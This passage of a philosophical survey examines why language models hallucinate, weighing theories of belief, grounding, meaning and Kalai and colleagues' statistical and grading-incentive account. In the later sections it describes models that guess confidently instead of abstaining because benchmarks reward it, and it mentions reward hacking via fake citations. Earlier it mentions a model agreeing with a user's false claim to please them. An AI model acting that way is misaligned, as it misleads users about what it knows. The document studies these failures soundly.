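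Goldstein and Levinstein allow that these conditions can be met to different degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of them a little. Even so, the evidence is enough to refute Pinker's remark that nothing in a model corresponds to a proposition, because something in Othello-GPT corresponds to the proposition that a certain square is black. But Othello-GPT learned from games that all followed the rules, in a world of 64 squares, so this result doesn't show that a general chatbot marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that belief might require a model to tag claims as true or false and to use those tags when it writes, and they say that they have no full answer to whether models do so. This requirement is close to Mácha's first condition, a definite truth value.

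They also leave open whether models act as belief requires. On most theories, believing that a shop is open involves being ready to go there if one wants milk. For interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Davidson, a system has beliefs if they are part of the best explanation of what it does. Coding agents fit that description well, since they divide a task into steps, run tests and revise a failed plan. But users set the agents' goals, and the agents that Goldstein and Levinstein describe begin each session with no memory of the last.

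They think the most serious threat is instability, because a slight change of wording can make a model behave very differently. One possible reply they suggest is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied answers. The first reply makes beliefs short-lived, so anything reliable across conversations isn't a single agent's belief. The second would mean that some false answers are not failures of representation.

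### How text could connect a model to the world

A structure inside a model might match the structure of colours and still not be about colours, since other things could share that structure. To be about colours, it must also be connected to the world, and in a model trained on text, only the text could provide that connection.

Language models may inherit the reference of the names they use. On the account of names associated with the philosopher Saul Kripke, a name refers through a chain of use that leads back to the person who first received it. People can talk about Aristotle without having met him because they learned the name from others. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), argues that training extends such chains to language models by linking their output to earlier uses of a name. A random letter generator that happened to print "Kripke was a philosopher" would have made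 no claim about Kripke, because its output has no such link.

The argument is weakest on intention, because using a name may require intending to use it as others have. Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states like ours, and maintains that their words refer anyway. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* takes the opposite position, that only a speaker's attitudes can settle which of many possible meanings an expression has. If Koch is right, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a false claim about Sydney even when a model writes it. But this conclusion is about the model's output, and little follows from it about the hidden states that produce that output.

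In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a model's hidden states, which are lists of numbers, could refer to anything without a human interpreter to supply the meaning. They set two requirements. The first is that a state carries information about something, as smoke carries information about fire. Hidden states meet this requirement indirectly, through training text, as with Elon Musk's name. Most people's connection to enriched uranium is equally indirect, but they can still think and talk about it.

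The second requirement is that the state has the function of carrying the information. Carrying information is not enough by itself, because every effect carries information about its cause. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is the reason hearts have survived. Functions also make error possible. Evolution selected some neurons in the visual system to detect edges, so when certain illusions make them fire where there is no edge, they misrepresent what is there.

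Training selects which internal states a language model keeps. In pretraining, success at predicting the next token depends only on the text, so it seems to give these states no function beyond language. Post-training keeps states because they help produce accurate answers, which gives them the function of carrying information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that pretraining can sometimes do the same in limited domains. For instance, a model that predicts moves in a board game does better if it tracks the board. On their account, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a connection to the world.

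This bears on Mácha's third condition, the link to something that can be checked. His objections to post-training and to grounding words concern how often a model is right, but a state that can be wrong about the world can already be true or false. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models have any idea what truth is.

It is less clear which function post-training selects for. Raters can reward only what seems accurate to them, so a state might acquire the function of tracking what convinces raters rather than what is accurate.

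In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) raises the more radical objection that grounding, if it is real, is not a relation within language, so every theory of it only adds another description. But a description of something outside language can still be correct, as a written account of digestion can be. The objection also proves too much, because it would rule out any theory of how human words connect to the world.

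*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) defends the more modest position that any reference models have derives from human dealings with the world, which training turns into stable numerical patterns that affect the output. That would be enough here, because a model with a second-hand connection to Canberra can still be right or wrong about it.

### Charity and the error rate

In the 1970s, Davidson and David Lewis asked how an interpreter could work out, from scratch, what a stranger believes and means. Davidson, who called the task radical interpretation, allowed the interpreter to use only the stranger's behaviour, while Lewis allowed every physical fact. Chalmers proposes a version for computers, in which the interpreter works out a system's attitudes from its weights, activations, training history and surroundings. This is more practical than interpreting a person, because researchers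 can inspect nearly everything inside a model.

An interpreter has to work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together. Suppose a stranger says "blick" whenever it rains. The interpreter can naturally conclude that "blick" means rain, but only by assuming that the stranger is usually right about the weather. If the stranger were usually wrong, the word could mean almost anything. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should therefore interpret speakers so that most of what they hold true is true by the interpreter's own standards. Mácha quotes Davidson's claim that "disagreement and agreement alike are intelligible only against a background of massive agreement". Davidson considers charity more than a rule of method, because he thinks a creature that nobody could interpret in this way would have no beliefs.

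Mácha points out that Chalmers borrows radical interpretation without discussing the principle of charity, and argues that language models fail the test this principle sets because they hallucinate and contradict themselves too often for the necessary background of agreement to form. If so, there would be no reason to credit them with beliefs.

Chalmers discusses unreliability separately from charity. He says that people also give many wrong answers, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. In his view, models are consistently right on many subjects, which suggests that they have true beliefs. When they consistently give the same wrong answer, they probably have a false belief. When their answer varies with the wording of the question, they have no stable belief. This also happens with people, in cases the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing".

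Neither Mácha nor Chalmers gives a number. Davidson's standard requires at least a majority of truths, so Mácha's argument works only if most of what a model would assert is false or too inconsistent to count. Chalmers's argument requires much less, since a model could get nine out of ten obscure birthdays wrong and still have true beliefs about capital cities.

The result also depends on which claims are counted. Tests of hallucination often use difficult questions, whereas the principle of charity covers everything a speaker assumes. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital is still right that Australia is a country, that it has a capital and that Sydney is one of its cities. If a model gets 60 out of 100 hard questions wrong, and each answer relies on four ordinary facts that it has right, only 60 of the 500 claims involved, or 12%, are false. A very poor test score is therefore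 compatible with Davidson's standard, and Mácha's argument fails if it depends on the error rate alone.

Mácha has a better case when a model's answers are inconsistent. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, and no interpretation makes all three true. Chalmers could reply that the model has no stable belief in such cases, and most of the remaining, stable answers might well be true. But models tend to confabulate on the same subjects where their answers are unstable, so he would be conceding that they have no definite belief on those subjects. He and Mácha would then disagree only about stable answers, such as the one about Canberra. A lack of definite belief on some subjects could also explain why a model gets some facts right and invents others, which a general lack of propositions could not.

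Mácha changes the argument when he answers the point that people make mistakes too. A human mistake, he says, is a failure within a system of beliefs that is capable of justification, whereas a model produces all its output, true and false, by the same statistical mechanism, with no belief state that could succeed or fail. If so, the error rate is irrelevant, because even a model that erred once in a million answers would have no beliefs, and the principle of charity would not apply to it.

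The argument from mechanism also assumes that models have no internal states that work like beliefs, which Chalmers disputes, as do Goldstein and Levinstein. A model could have such states even if the same mechanism produces its true and false statements. The same visual neurons produce both accurate sight and the illusion of an edge, and nobody infers from this that the neurons represent nothing.

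Mácha is nevertheless right not to rely on the rate alone, because scores by themselves are weak evidence either way about what a model represents. Millière and Buckner warn that a model can succeed on a test because its training data included the questions, and can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

### Rival sets of beliefs

Even if models do have beliefs, there may be no single correct account of what those beliefs are. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees. The model may believe that Sydney is the capital, it may believe that Canberra is but aim to please the user, or it may have beliefs only about text, including the belief that "Sydney" usually comes next in such a conversation. All three combinations of belief and goal produce the same word. Chalmers grants that theories based on how a system uses its states often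 leave this kind of indeterminacy. He also finds it "tricky" to say whether a model's attitudes concern only words or the world as well.

Looking inside the model does not automatically remove the problem. A probe that separates true statements from false ones might be detecting a state that tracks what most people say, because what most people say matches the truth on most examples.

One reply is to combine evidence about what causes an internal state with evidence about what that state causes. In Othello-GPT, a certain state appears when a square is black, and altering it makes the model play as though the square were white. A rival interpretation would have to explain both facts. This approach works well for a board game, where researchers know the true position and which moves are legal. It is much harder to apply to everything a chatbot might be asked.

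Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for counting a model's internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The state should usually be right about capitals, for example, and should not mark both "Canberra is the capital" and its denial as true. It should also work the same way for chemistry as for geography, and it should influence the model's answer. These criteria rule out many other candidates. A state that tracks popular opinion would fail on accuracy because it would be wrong about common myths, and a state that doesn't affect the model's output would fail on use. It is still unsettled whether any current model meets all four.

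Coelho Mollo and Millière are less worried about indeterminacy. They treat theories of content as scientific tools for explaining behaviour and think it is misguided to demand perfectly determinate meanings. In a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they add that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly alien. A model might track features of the world that are useful for prediction or reward but match no human concept. A thought log would then be at best a rough translation, because no human sentence would capture exactly what the model represented.

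Some of the rival accounts make different predictions, so explaining hallucination does not require settling every such ambiguity. A model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital should also say so to a user who has expressed no opinion. A model that said "Sydney" only to agree with the user should go back to "Canberra" once the user stops insisting. A model with beliefs only about text might go back too, so behaviour would not distinguish it from the model that was only agreeing. Researchers would have to look for an internal state that still marks Canberra as the capital while the model writes "Sydney".

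## The view that text prediction has no relation to truth

Some critics think that predicting text is a different activity from stating what is true, so they see little point in searching a model for a state that marks Canberra as Australia's capital. If they are right, neither cleaner data nor a better way of representing propositions would fix the underlying problem.

### Predicting words and knowing facts

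Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, separates the "bare-bones" model, which only computes which tokens are likely to come next, from the product that a company builds around it. In Shanahan's account, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words usually follow those words in human text. The model does the same thing whether the likely continuation is a fact about the world ("Neil Armstrong"), a fact about an invented world ("The Shire", as the place Frodo Baggins went home to), or hardly a fact at all ("little star", after "Twinkle twinkle").

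Shanahan concludes that a bare model does not really know that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Perhaps it "knows" that the word "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that is different from knowing where Burundi is. If predicting the next word counted as knowing a fact, a model that continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little" would know that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense. A person who gives the same answer about Rwanda can look at a map or ask someone better informed, and then change their mind. Shanahan thinks that having beliefs about the world requires this ability to respond to evidence.

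He also makes the stronger claim that a model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of what it predicts, because the model has no access to anything outside the text. This doesn't follow, since Othello-GPT was never shown a board, yet its internal states tracked which squares held black discs.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate. He rejects many readers' interpretation that he considered a chatbot "just" a next-token predictor that could never have beliefs. He says the word is most naturally used when, for example, someone wonders whether a pot is full of water, walks over, looks inside and reports back. A simple chatbot cannot do this, but the word becomes more fitting as systems gain vision, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot. By that standard, the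 word fits a chatbot that searches the web and corrects itself better than it fits the bare model.

Shanahan argues in his earlier paper that post-training changes little, because a model trained on human ratings still produces a distribution over tokens, only "slightly skewed" toward likely words that the raters would also approve of.

The skew can be large, though. As Arai and Tsugawa (2024) set out in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, this kind of training maximises the average reward, r, minus β times a penalty for moving away from the earlier model's probabilities. By a standard result, the ideal model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β is 0.1, and the earlier model answered a question correctly 1% of the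 time. The odds of a correct answer, which were 1 to 99, would increase by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so the model would be right 99.6% of the time.

The output is still a distribution over tokens, as Shanahan says, but the likely words for that question are now almost always the correct ones. His contrast between likely and correct words therefore applies mainly to models that learn from text and ratings, and much less to models trained on answers that a program can check. His point about belief applies to both kinds of model, because answering more checked questions correctly does not enable a model to test a claim by observing the world.

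### Bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces "bullshit". They take the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as saying that a bullshitter might not mislead anyone about the facts, but "what he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." For example, a student who hasn't read a book might pretend to be reporting what is in it.

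Hicks and his colleagues call speech soft bullshit when the speaker is indifferent to truth, and hard bullshit when the speaker also intends to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They think ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions, because without intentions it can't intend to convey truths, and any intentions it does have come from its design, which aims at convincing, human-like text. Calling the output hard bullshit is more contentious, because ChatGPT's function of imitating a normal speaker would have to count as an intention. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the system usually perceives the world and misperceives it when it says something false, whereas the same process produces both its true and its false statements.

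Frankfurt's remark about deception is a problem for the comparison. To mislead people about what one is doing, one has to understand what an honest speaker does. The student knows that claims about the book ought to be true and ignores that norm. If a model represents nothing as true or false, as *Language Without Propositions* maintains, it does not understand the norm and so cannot ignore it. Calling it a bullshitter would then attribute to it an understanding it lacks.

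Soft bullshit avoids this difficulty by requiring only indifference to truth. But a pocket calculator is just as indifferent, and it is rarely wrong. Hicks and his colleagues consider a similar objection about rocks, and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like a set of claims. A calculator's display also looks like a claim, though a simple one. So we can't infer how often a system is wrong from its indifference in this thin sense. In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject "bullshitting", "hallucination" and "confabulation" because, they argue, none of these metaphors helps people understand a chatbot's factual mistakes.

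The claim that language models are designed to sound right rather than be right depends on how developers train them. Training on human ratings supports the claim, because raters reward answers that seem right to them. But a model trained with a program that rewards only correct answers is, to that extent, designed for correctness. The claim that a model without intentions cannot intend to tell the truth applies to every machine, however developers train it.

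### Words without a speaker

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further, arguing that a model's output is meaningless and so neither true nor false. Their first premise is that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that she sees the animal. In fact it is a baseball bat, and everyone else assumes that is what she means. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention must have settled what "bat" meant. Such an intention can be unconscious, since it is enough that her thought about the animal explains why she spoke.

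The second premise is that language models cannot have intentions of this kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that the tokens a model processes often don't match meaningful units of language, and that the same architecture can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, with no indication that its data are words. They also say that a model uses the same list of numbers for "bat" whether the word refers to the animal or the sports equipment.

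That last claim is true only of the numbers that enter the first layer, because later layers give "bat" different numbers in different contexts. This difference does not amount to an intention, but it could help determine which meaning "bat" has, which nothing in a model can do according to the argument.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument that doesn't depend on this detail. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its text had the same statistical properties, a model trained on it would have the same weights as one trained on English, so training seems to depend on the text's form and not its meaning. But it is hard to change the meanings while keeping the text the same. If "cat" and "dog" swapped meanings, truthful speakers would write that dogs purr. The text could stay the same if someone chose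 the new meanings so that every sentence kept its truth value, but then each of the model's sentences would also have the same truth value in both languages.

They treat all post-training as further token prediction. This is inaccurate for training with checked rewards, where the model writes a whole answer and a program scores it without showing the model the correct next token. Their conclusion might still hold, because a reward for correct sums does not obviously give a model the intention to communicate anything.

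Even so, Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from these outputs. If an ant traced "A bat is stuck in the window" in the sand, a passer-by would read it as English, although the ant had said nothing. People read a chatbot's output in the same way, by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and they choose the interpretation most likely to teach them something. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with "a bat", they take it to mean the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that readers assign in this way "ersatz meaning". Strictly speaking, readers who learn from it are not relying on anyone's testimony.

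This concession barely changes the problem of hallucination. They describe hallucinations as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation, and such sentences can mislead a reader whether or not they have real meanings.

### Knowledge that does not guide behaviour

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) grants that chatbots have knowledge, in roughly the sense that books contain it, but denies that they act on it. His main example is chess. A chatbot can recite all the rules, including obscure ones that many amateurs don't know, and then make an illegal move in the middle of a decent game. In his view, it learned to recite the rules from texts about them and learned to play from records of games, but nothing connects the two abilities.

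The argument has four premises:

1. What a chatbot states can stand as what it knows.
2. If a system acts on its knowledge, different knowledge would lead it to act differently.
3. Token prediction provides no mechanism for this, because a model learns statements about an activity and examples of the activity as separate patterns.
4. More training can make the two sets of patterns agree more often, but it cannot create the missing mechanism.

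Broersen concludes that more data will hide the gap without closing it. He expects the gap to be most visible in ethical behaviour, which he thinks is the hardest to learn because it involves the most abstract patterns.

An experiment could provide evidence against the first premise by finding hidden states that mark a claim as false while the model asserts it. The second premise is a definition, so it needs no test. The argument depends mostly on the third, which researchers can test by changing a model's output about a subject and checking whether its behaviour changes too. The edited model's advice that tourists go to Rome for the Eiffel Tower is weak evidence against this premise, because giving travel advice is closer to stating facts than playing chess is.

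To support the third premise, Broersen imagines a model trained on chess books that state the rules wrongly but contain only legal games. He expects it to recite the wrong rules and play by the right ones, with no sign of a conflict. He did not train such a model, but someone could. The result he expects would show that training can separate a model's statements from its behaviour when the training text separates them, but not that they are separate in a model trained on ordinary books, where the rules and the games agree. It would be more informative to teach a model a new rule without examples of play that follows it, and then observe how the model plays.

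Chatbots may instead make illegal moves because they lose track of the position. Someone playing blindfold may know every rule and still try to move a piece that is no longer on the board. If this is the explanation, showing chatbots the whole board before each move should prevent most of these errors, whereas it should help much less if the rules have no influence on their play.

The fourth premise is harder to test. Broersen expects training to disguise the gap, so a chatbot that never made an illegal move would not refute him. To do so, researchers would have to alter the chatbot's knowledge of a rule and find that its moves changed to match.

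Broersen concedes in a footnote that instructions in a prompt guide a chatbot's behaviour. This weakens his case considerably, because whatever a model writes becomes part of the text it works from. If it writes out the rule for castling before choosing a move, the rule can affect the move as an instruction would.

His explanation of hallucination is also hard to reconcile with his first premise. He calls hallucinations a symptom of the disconnect, but he identifies a chatbot's knowledge by what it states, and so accepts that truth-telling is the one behaviour that cannot diverge from knowledge. An invented birthday would then be part of the chatbot's knowledge, and the disconnect could not explain why it is false.

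Broersen doesn't discuss checked rewards. He thinks training on human ratings makes the gap worse, because the model receives the raters' verdicts but not their reasons. A program that penalised illegal moves would also give no reasons. But if a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and gets more answers right when it uses a rule it has stated, rewards for correct answers will favour using the rule. His claim that training leaves no room for a connection is therefore strongest for next-token prediction, but it is doubtful even there, since a rule stated early in a text often helps to predict what comes later.

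### Meaning as inference

Arai and Tsugawa also start from the idea that a model has no access to the world its text describes. They infer that if the meaning of a sentence were the conditions under which it is true of the world, a model's sentences would have no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are willing to call the outputs meaningless, but Arai and Tsugawa find this so counterintuitive that they look for a different theory of meaning.

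Arai and Tsugawa choose inferentialism, a theory developed by the American philosopher Robert Brandom. On this theory, the meaning of a sentence lies in its role in reasoning, including what follows from it by the standards of the people who use it. Part of understanding "This is an apple" is being ready to conclude "This is a fruit". This step doesn't need the extra premise that all apples are fruit, because the meanings of the words already make it a good one. Arai and Tsugawa argue that models learn such steps from how people use words, without anyone programming rules of logic into them. Brandom's theory starts from shared norms of language rather than a speaker's mind, so Arai and Tsugawa can also leave open whether models have intentions.

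On this view, truth doesn't require an internal state to match a fact. The word "true" works rather like a pronoun, referring back to something already said. Someone who calls "Canberra is the capital of Australia" true endorses that claim again, without describing a relation between the sentence and the world. An inferentialist can therefore regard the truth representation problem as misconceived, because solving it would mean finding an internal state that stands in a relation truth doesn't require.

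Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that following the right rules is not enough for meaning. An electrical circuit that gives an output only when both of its inputs are on matches the logical rule for "and", but it does not mean "and". This is a good objection to defining one word by one abstract pattern, but it is weaker against a theory based on thousands of connected inferences about apples, fruit, capitals and countries, since no simple circuit reproduces those.

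Some of Mácha's worries remain under inferentialism. Anyone who claims that Canberra is Australia's capital is committed to denying that Sydney is. A model that gives three different birthdays for the same man breaks such commitments. On this view, what Mácha would describe as a missing truth value is a failure of inference, which researchers can test for by comparing a model's answers.

The truth source problem also remains, since the inferences come from human text. Arai and Tsugawa propose a consensus theory of truth for models, based partly on training from human ratings. But many people remember a seahorse emoji, and their agreement does not make it part of the standard emoji set. Brandom distinguishes what people treat as correct from what is correct, partly to avoid this kind of relativism. Text and ratings give a model evidence only of what people treat as correct. Rewards based on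 a program's checks fit the consensus theory less well, because the program rejects a wrong calculation whether or not anyone agrees.

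## The view that statistics and incentives explain the errors

Explaining hallucination may not require a theory of meaning or belief. Kalai and colleagues treat false statements as ordinary statistical errors, like those of a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. In their view, the errors arise in pretraining for statistical reasons and survive post-training because of incentives. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for *Nature* and adds an experiment on grading.

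### Writing and judging

A language model gives every possible text a probability, so anyone can use it to classify texts, accepting as valid those whose probability is above some cut-off. Kalai and colleagues use this to show that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. They prove that a model that classifies texts poorly in this way must also write many errors, provided its probabilities are roughly in line with real text.

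The proof concerns a finite set of plausible texts, some valid and the rest errors. For hallucination, the errors are the texts that contain at least one falsehood. The training text, by assumption, contains none of them. The judge takes a test in which half of the texts come from the same source as the training text and the other half are random errors. With a cut-off of 1/|E|, the two error rates are linked as follows:

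err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and of errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts the judge accepts and the share of real text that they make up.

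One of the judge's two possible mistakes is to accept an error, which happens when the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to the judge's error rate.

The judge may also reject valid texts. Suppose the valid texts it rejects make up 30% of real text, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model must then give about 30% of its probability to texts below the cut-off. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|, which is tiny when errors far outnumber valid texts. Nearly all of the 30% therefore goes to errors, which is again twice the judge's 15% error rate.

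Suppose, for example, that the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is right and 364 are wrong. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

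The model went wrong even though nothing in its training text was false, because it had to assign probability to possible answers without evidence about which was correct.

### The calibration assumption

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes such errors, and neither does one that only repeats sentences from an error-free training text. Neither model contradicts the inequality, because both are badly calibrated. Where real text would give a date, the first puts all its probability on "I don't know", so δ is 1 and the lower bound falls below zero. The second gives no probability to any true sentence absent from its training text.

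Pretraining discourages both of these models, because it penalises a model for giving real text a low probability. If the texts above the cut-off made up 70% of real text but the model gave them only 60% of its probability, scaling up their probabilities would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training penalty under this kind of scaling, so it should be close to zero once training has settled. A small δ is a weak requirement, since even a model that gave every text the same probability would meet it. Kalai and colleagues also cite measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

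The assumption comes from an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). That paper covered only facts without a pattern. It did not include users' questions or the option of saying "I don't know", both of which the 2025 proof includes.

The result applies to models straight after pretraining. A developer could easily build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of questions and answers with a calculator and having the system reply "I don't know" to everything else. This system would have to be miscalibrated, and Kalai and colleagues say that a well-behaved chatbot should be miscalibrated too.

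This only appears to conflict with *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which classifies confident hallucination as a kind of *mis*calibration and calls for developers to train for better calibration. That paper uses "calibration" to mean that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In the birthday example, the model's probabilities perfectly reflect its ignorance, so it is calibrated in the sense used in the proof. But it writes "She was born on 7 March" with no sign of that ignorance, which is the overconfidence that concerns Hu and colleagues.

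### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how many errors to expect, Kalai and colleagues apply the inequality to what they call arbitrary facts. Their theorem has four conditions:

- Each question has one right answer, which is equally likely to be any of the candidates, and no answer gives a clue to another.
- The training text consists of N examples, each of which pairs a question with the right answer or with "I don't know".
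- The questions that the model later faces come from the same distribution as those in the training text.
- There is only one way to write each answer.

Birthdays fit the first condition well. Nationalities would not, because a person's name often gives a clue. The key quantity is the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

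err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If a fifth of the birthday examples are singletons, a pretrained model should therefore get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The "about" matters for small collections. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum is 18% with 100 million examples but less than 8% with one million. The theorem also includes an upper limit: with 100 million examples, a suitable calibrated method would err on no more than about 20.1%. So the singleton rate is close to the best that a calibrated model can do.

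The method behind the upper limit memorises every fact it sees, even a single time, and errs only on facts it has never seen. The result therefore does not mean that models get wrong the facts they have seen once. Singletons matter because they indicate how much is missing, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collection has ten mentions of birthdays: five of Albert Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's and one each for two people with obituaries in a local paper. Two of the ten are singletons, so Turing's method estimates that about a fifth of further mentions would concern somebody who is not in the collection. A model that answers questions about those people as often as real text does will have to guess.

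By contrast, nearly all capital cities appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem does not imply that models must get them wrong. This fits the observation that models rarely do. Kalai and colleagues add that a later experimental study by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

### Grading that rewards guessing

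Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" about the missing birthdays. But when Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, without a web search, all three gave wrong answers and none expressed uncertainty. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

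Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but its instructions could lead a grader to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by these scores, so a model that guesses when unsure can beat one with the same knowledge that says "I don't know". In one test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, but o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini to only 20.8%.

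They propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) If a model's answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is c − 3(1 − c) = 4c − 3 points, which is positive only if c is above 75%. Answering gains 0.2 points on average when c is 80% and loses 0.6 when c is 60%. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. At 0% it loses none, which is the same as scoring by ordinary accuracy.

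Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school examinations do it. The new element is telling the model the penalty in the question. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer does best when the penalty is high, and a model that guesses more does best when it is low, so no single model can do best in both cases. If the question states the penalty, one model can adjust how readily it guesses.

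To test this, Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safeguard. The safeguard made the model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. It reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced their accuracy. Gemini's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the questions came with a rule equivalent to losing one point per mistake, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also raised the other three models' scores.

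The experiment shows how a scoring rule can make a useful safeguard look harmful. It does not show that past scoring rules caused today's hallucinations, which is a claim about years of decisions inside companies. One result also suggests that incentives do not fully explain the errors. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. They guessed too often despite being given the rule, perhaps because they misestimated their chances of being right or because earlier training had left them with a tendency to answer.

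A model may invent an answer because it cannot retrieve the fact or because training has rewarded it for not abstaining. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest reply would be different in each case.

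*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides direct evidence that rewards matter. Researchers trained several models with a reward for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward substantially reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. If the models had abstained at random, they would have lost right answers in the same proportion as wrong ones, so they must have had some information about which answers were doubtful. However, the result does not prove that earlier rewards caused the models to answer when unsure, because a new reward could also change a habit that had another cause.

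Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence target when they ask a chatbot a question, so a model that abstains well in tests that state one might not do so in ordinary use. The three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" also leave out replies such as "probably in the autumn", which may be the most useful answer to a question about a birthday.

### The proof that every model must err

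In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a "ground truth function", which assigns the correct output to every input. They use results from learning theory to show that no computable model can learn every computable function, so every model must hallucinate on something.

The proof uses diagonalisation. It starts with a numbered list of models and a numbered list of all possible questions. The right answer to question 1 is defined to differ from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 to differ from those of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every question after it. Every other model is likewise wrong from its own number onwards, so each model on the list errs on infinitely many questions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*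 (Cossio, 2025) concludes that no model can rid itself of hallucination by its own means, such as reasoning step by step, and that outside help will always be necessary.

In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha finds the proof too narrow because diagonalisation depends on self-reference, and models also hallucinate in tasks that don't involve it. He is right that the proof doesn't explain ordinary mistakes, although self-reference is not quite the reason. Even when the questions on the list are ordinary, the right answers are artificial, because the person constructing the proof chooses them to contradict the models. Nobody chose Australia's capital that way, and a simple table of countries and capitals is enough to answer every question about capitals correctly.

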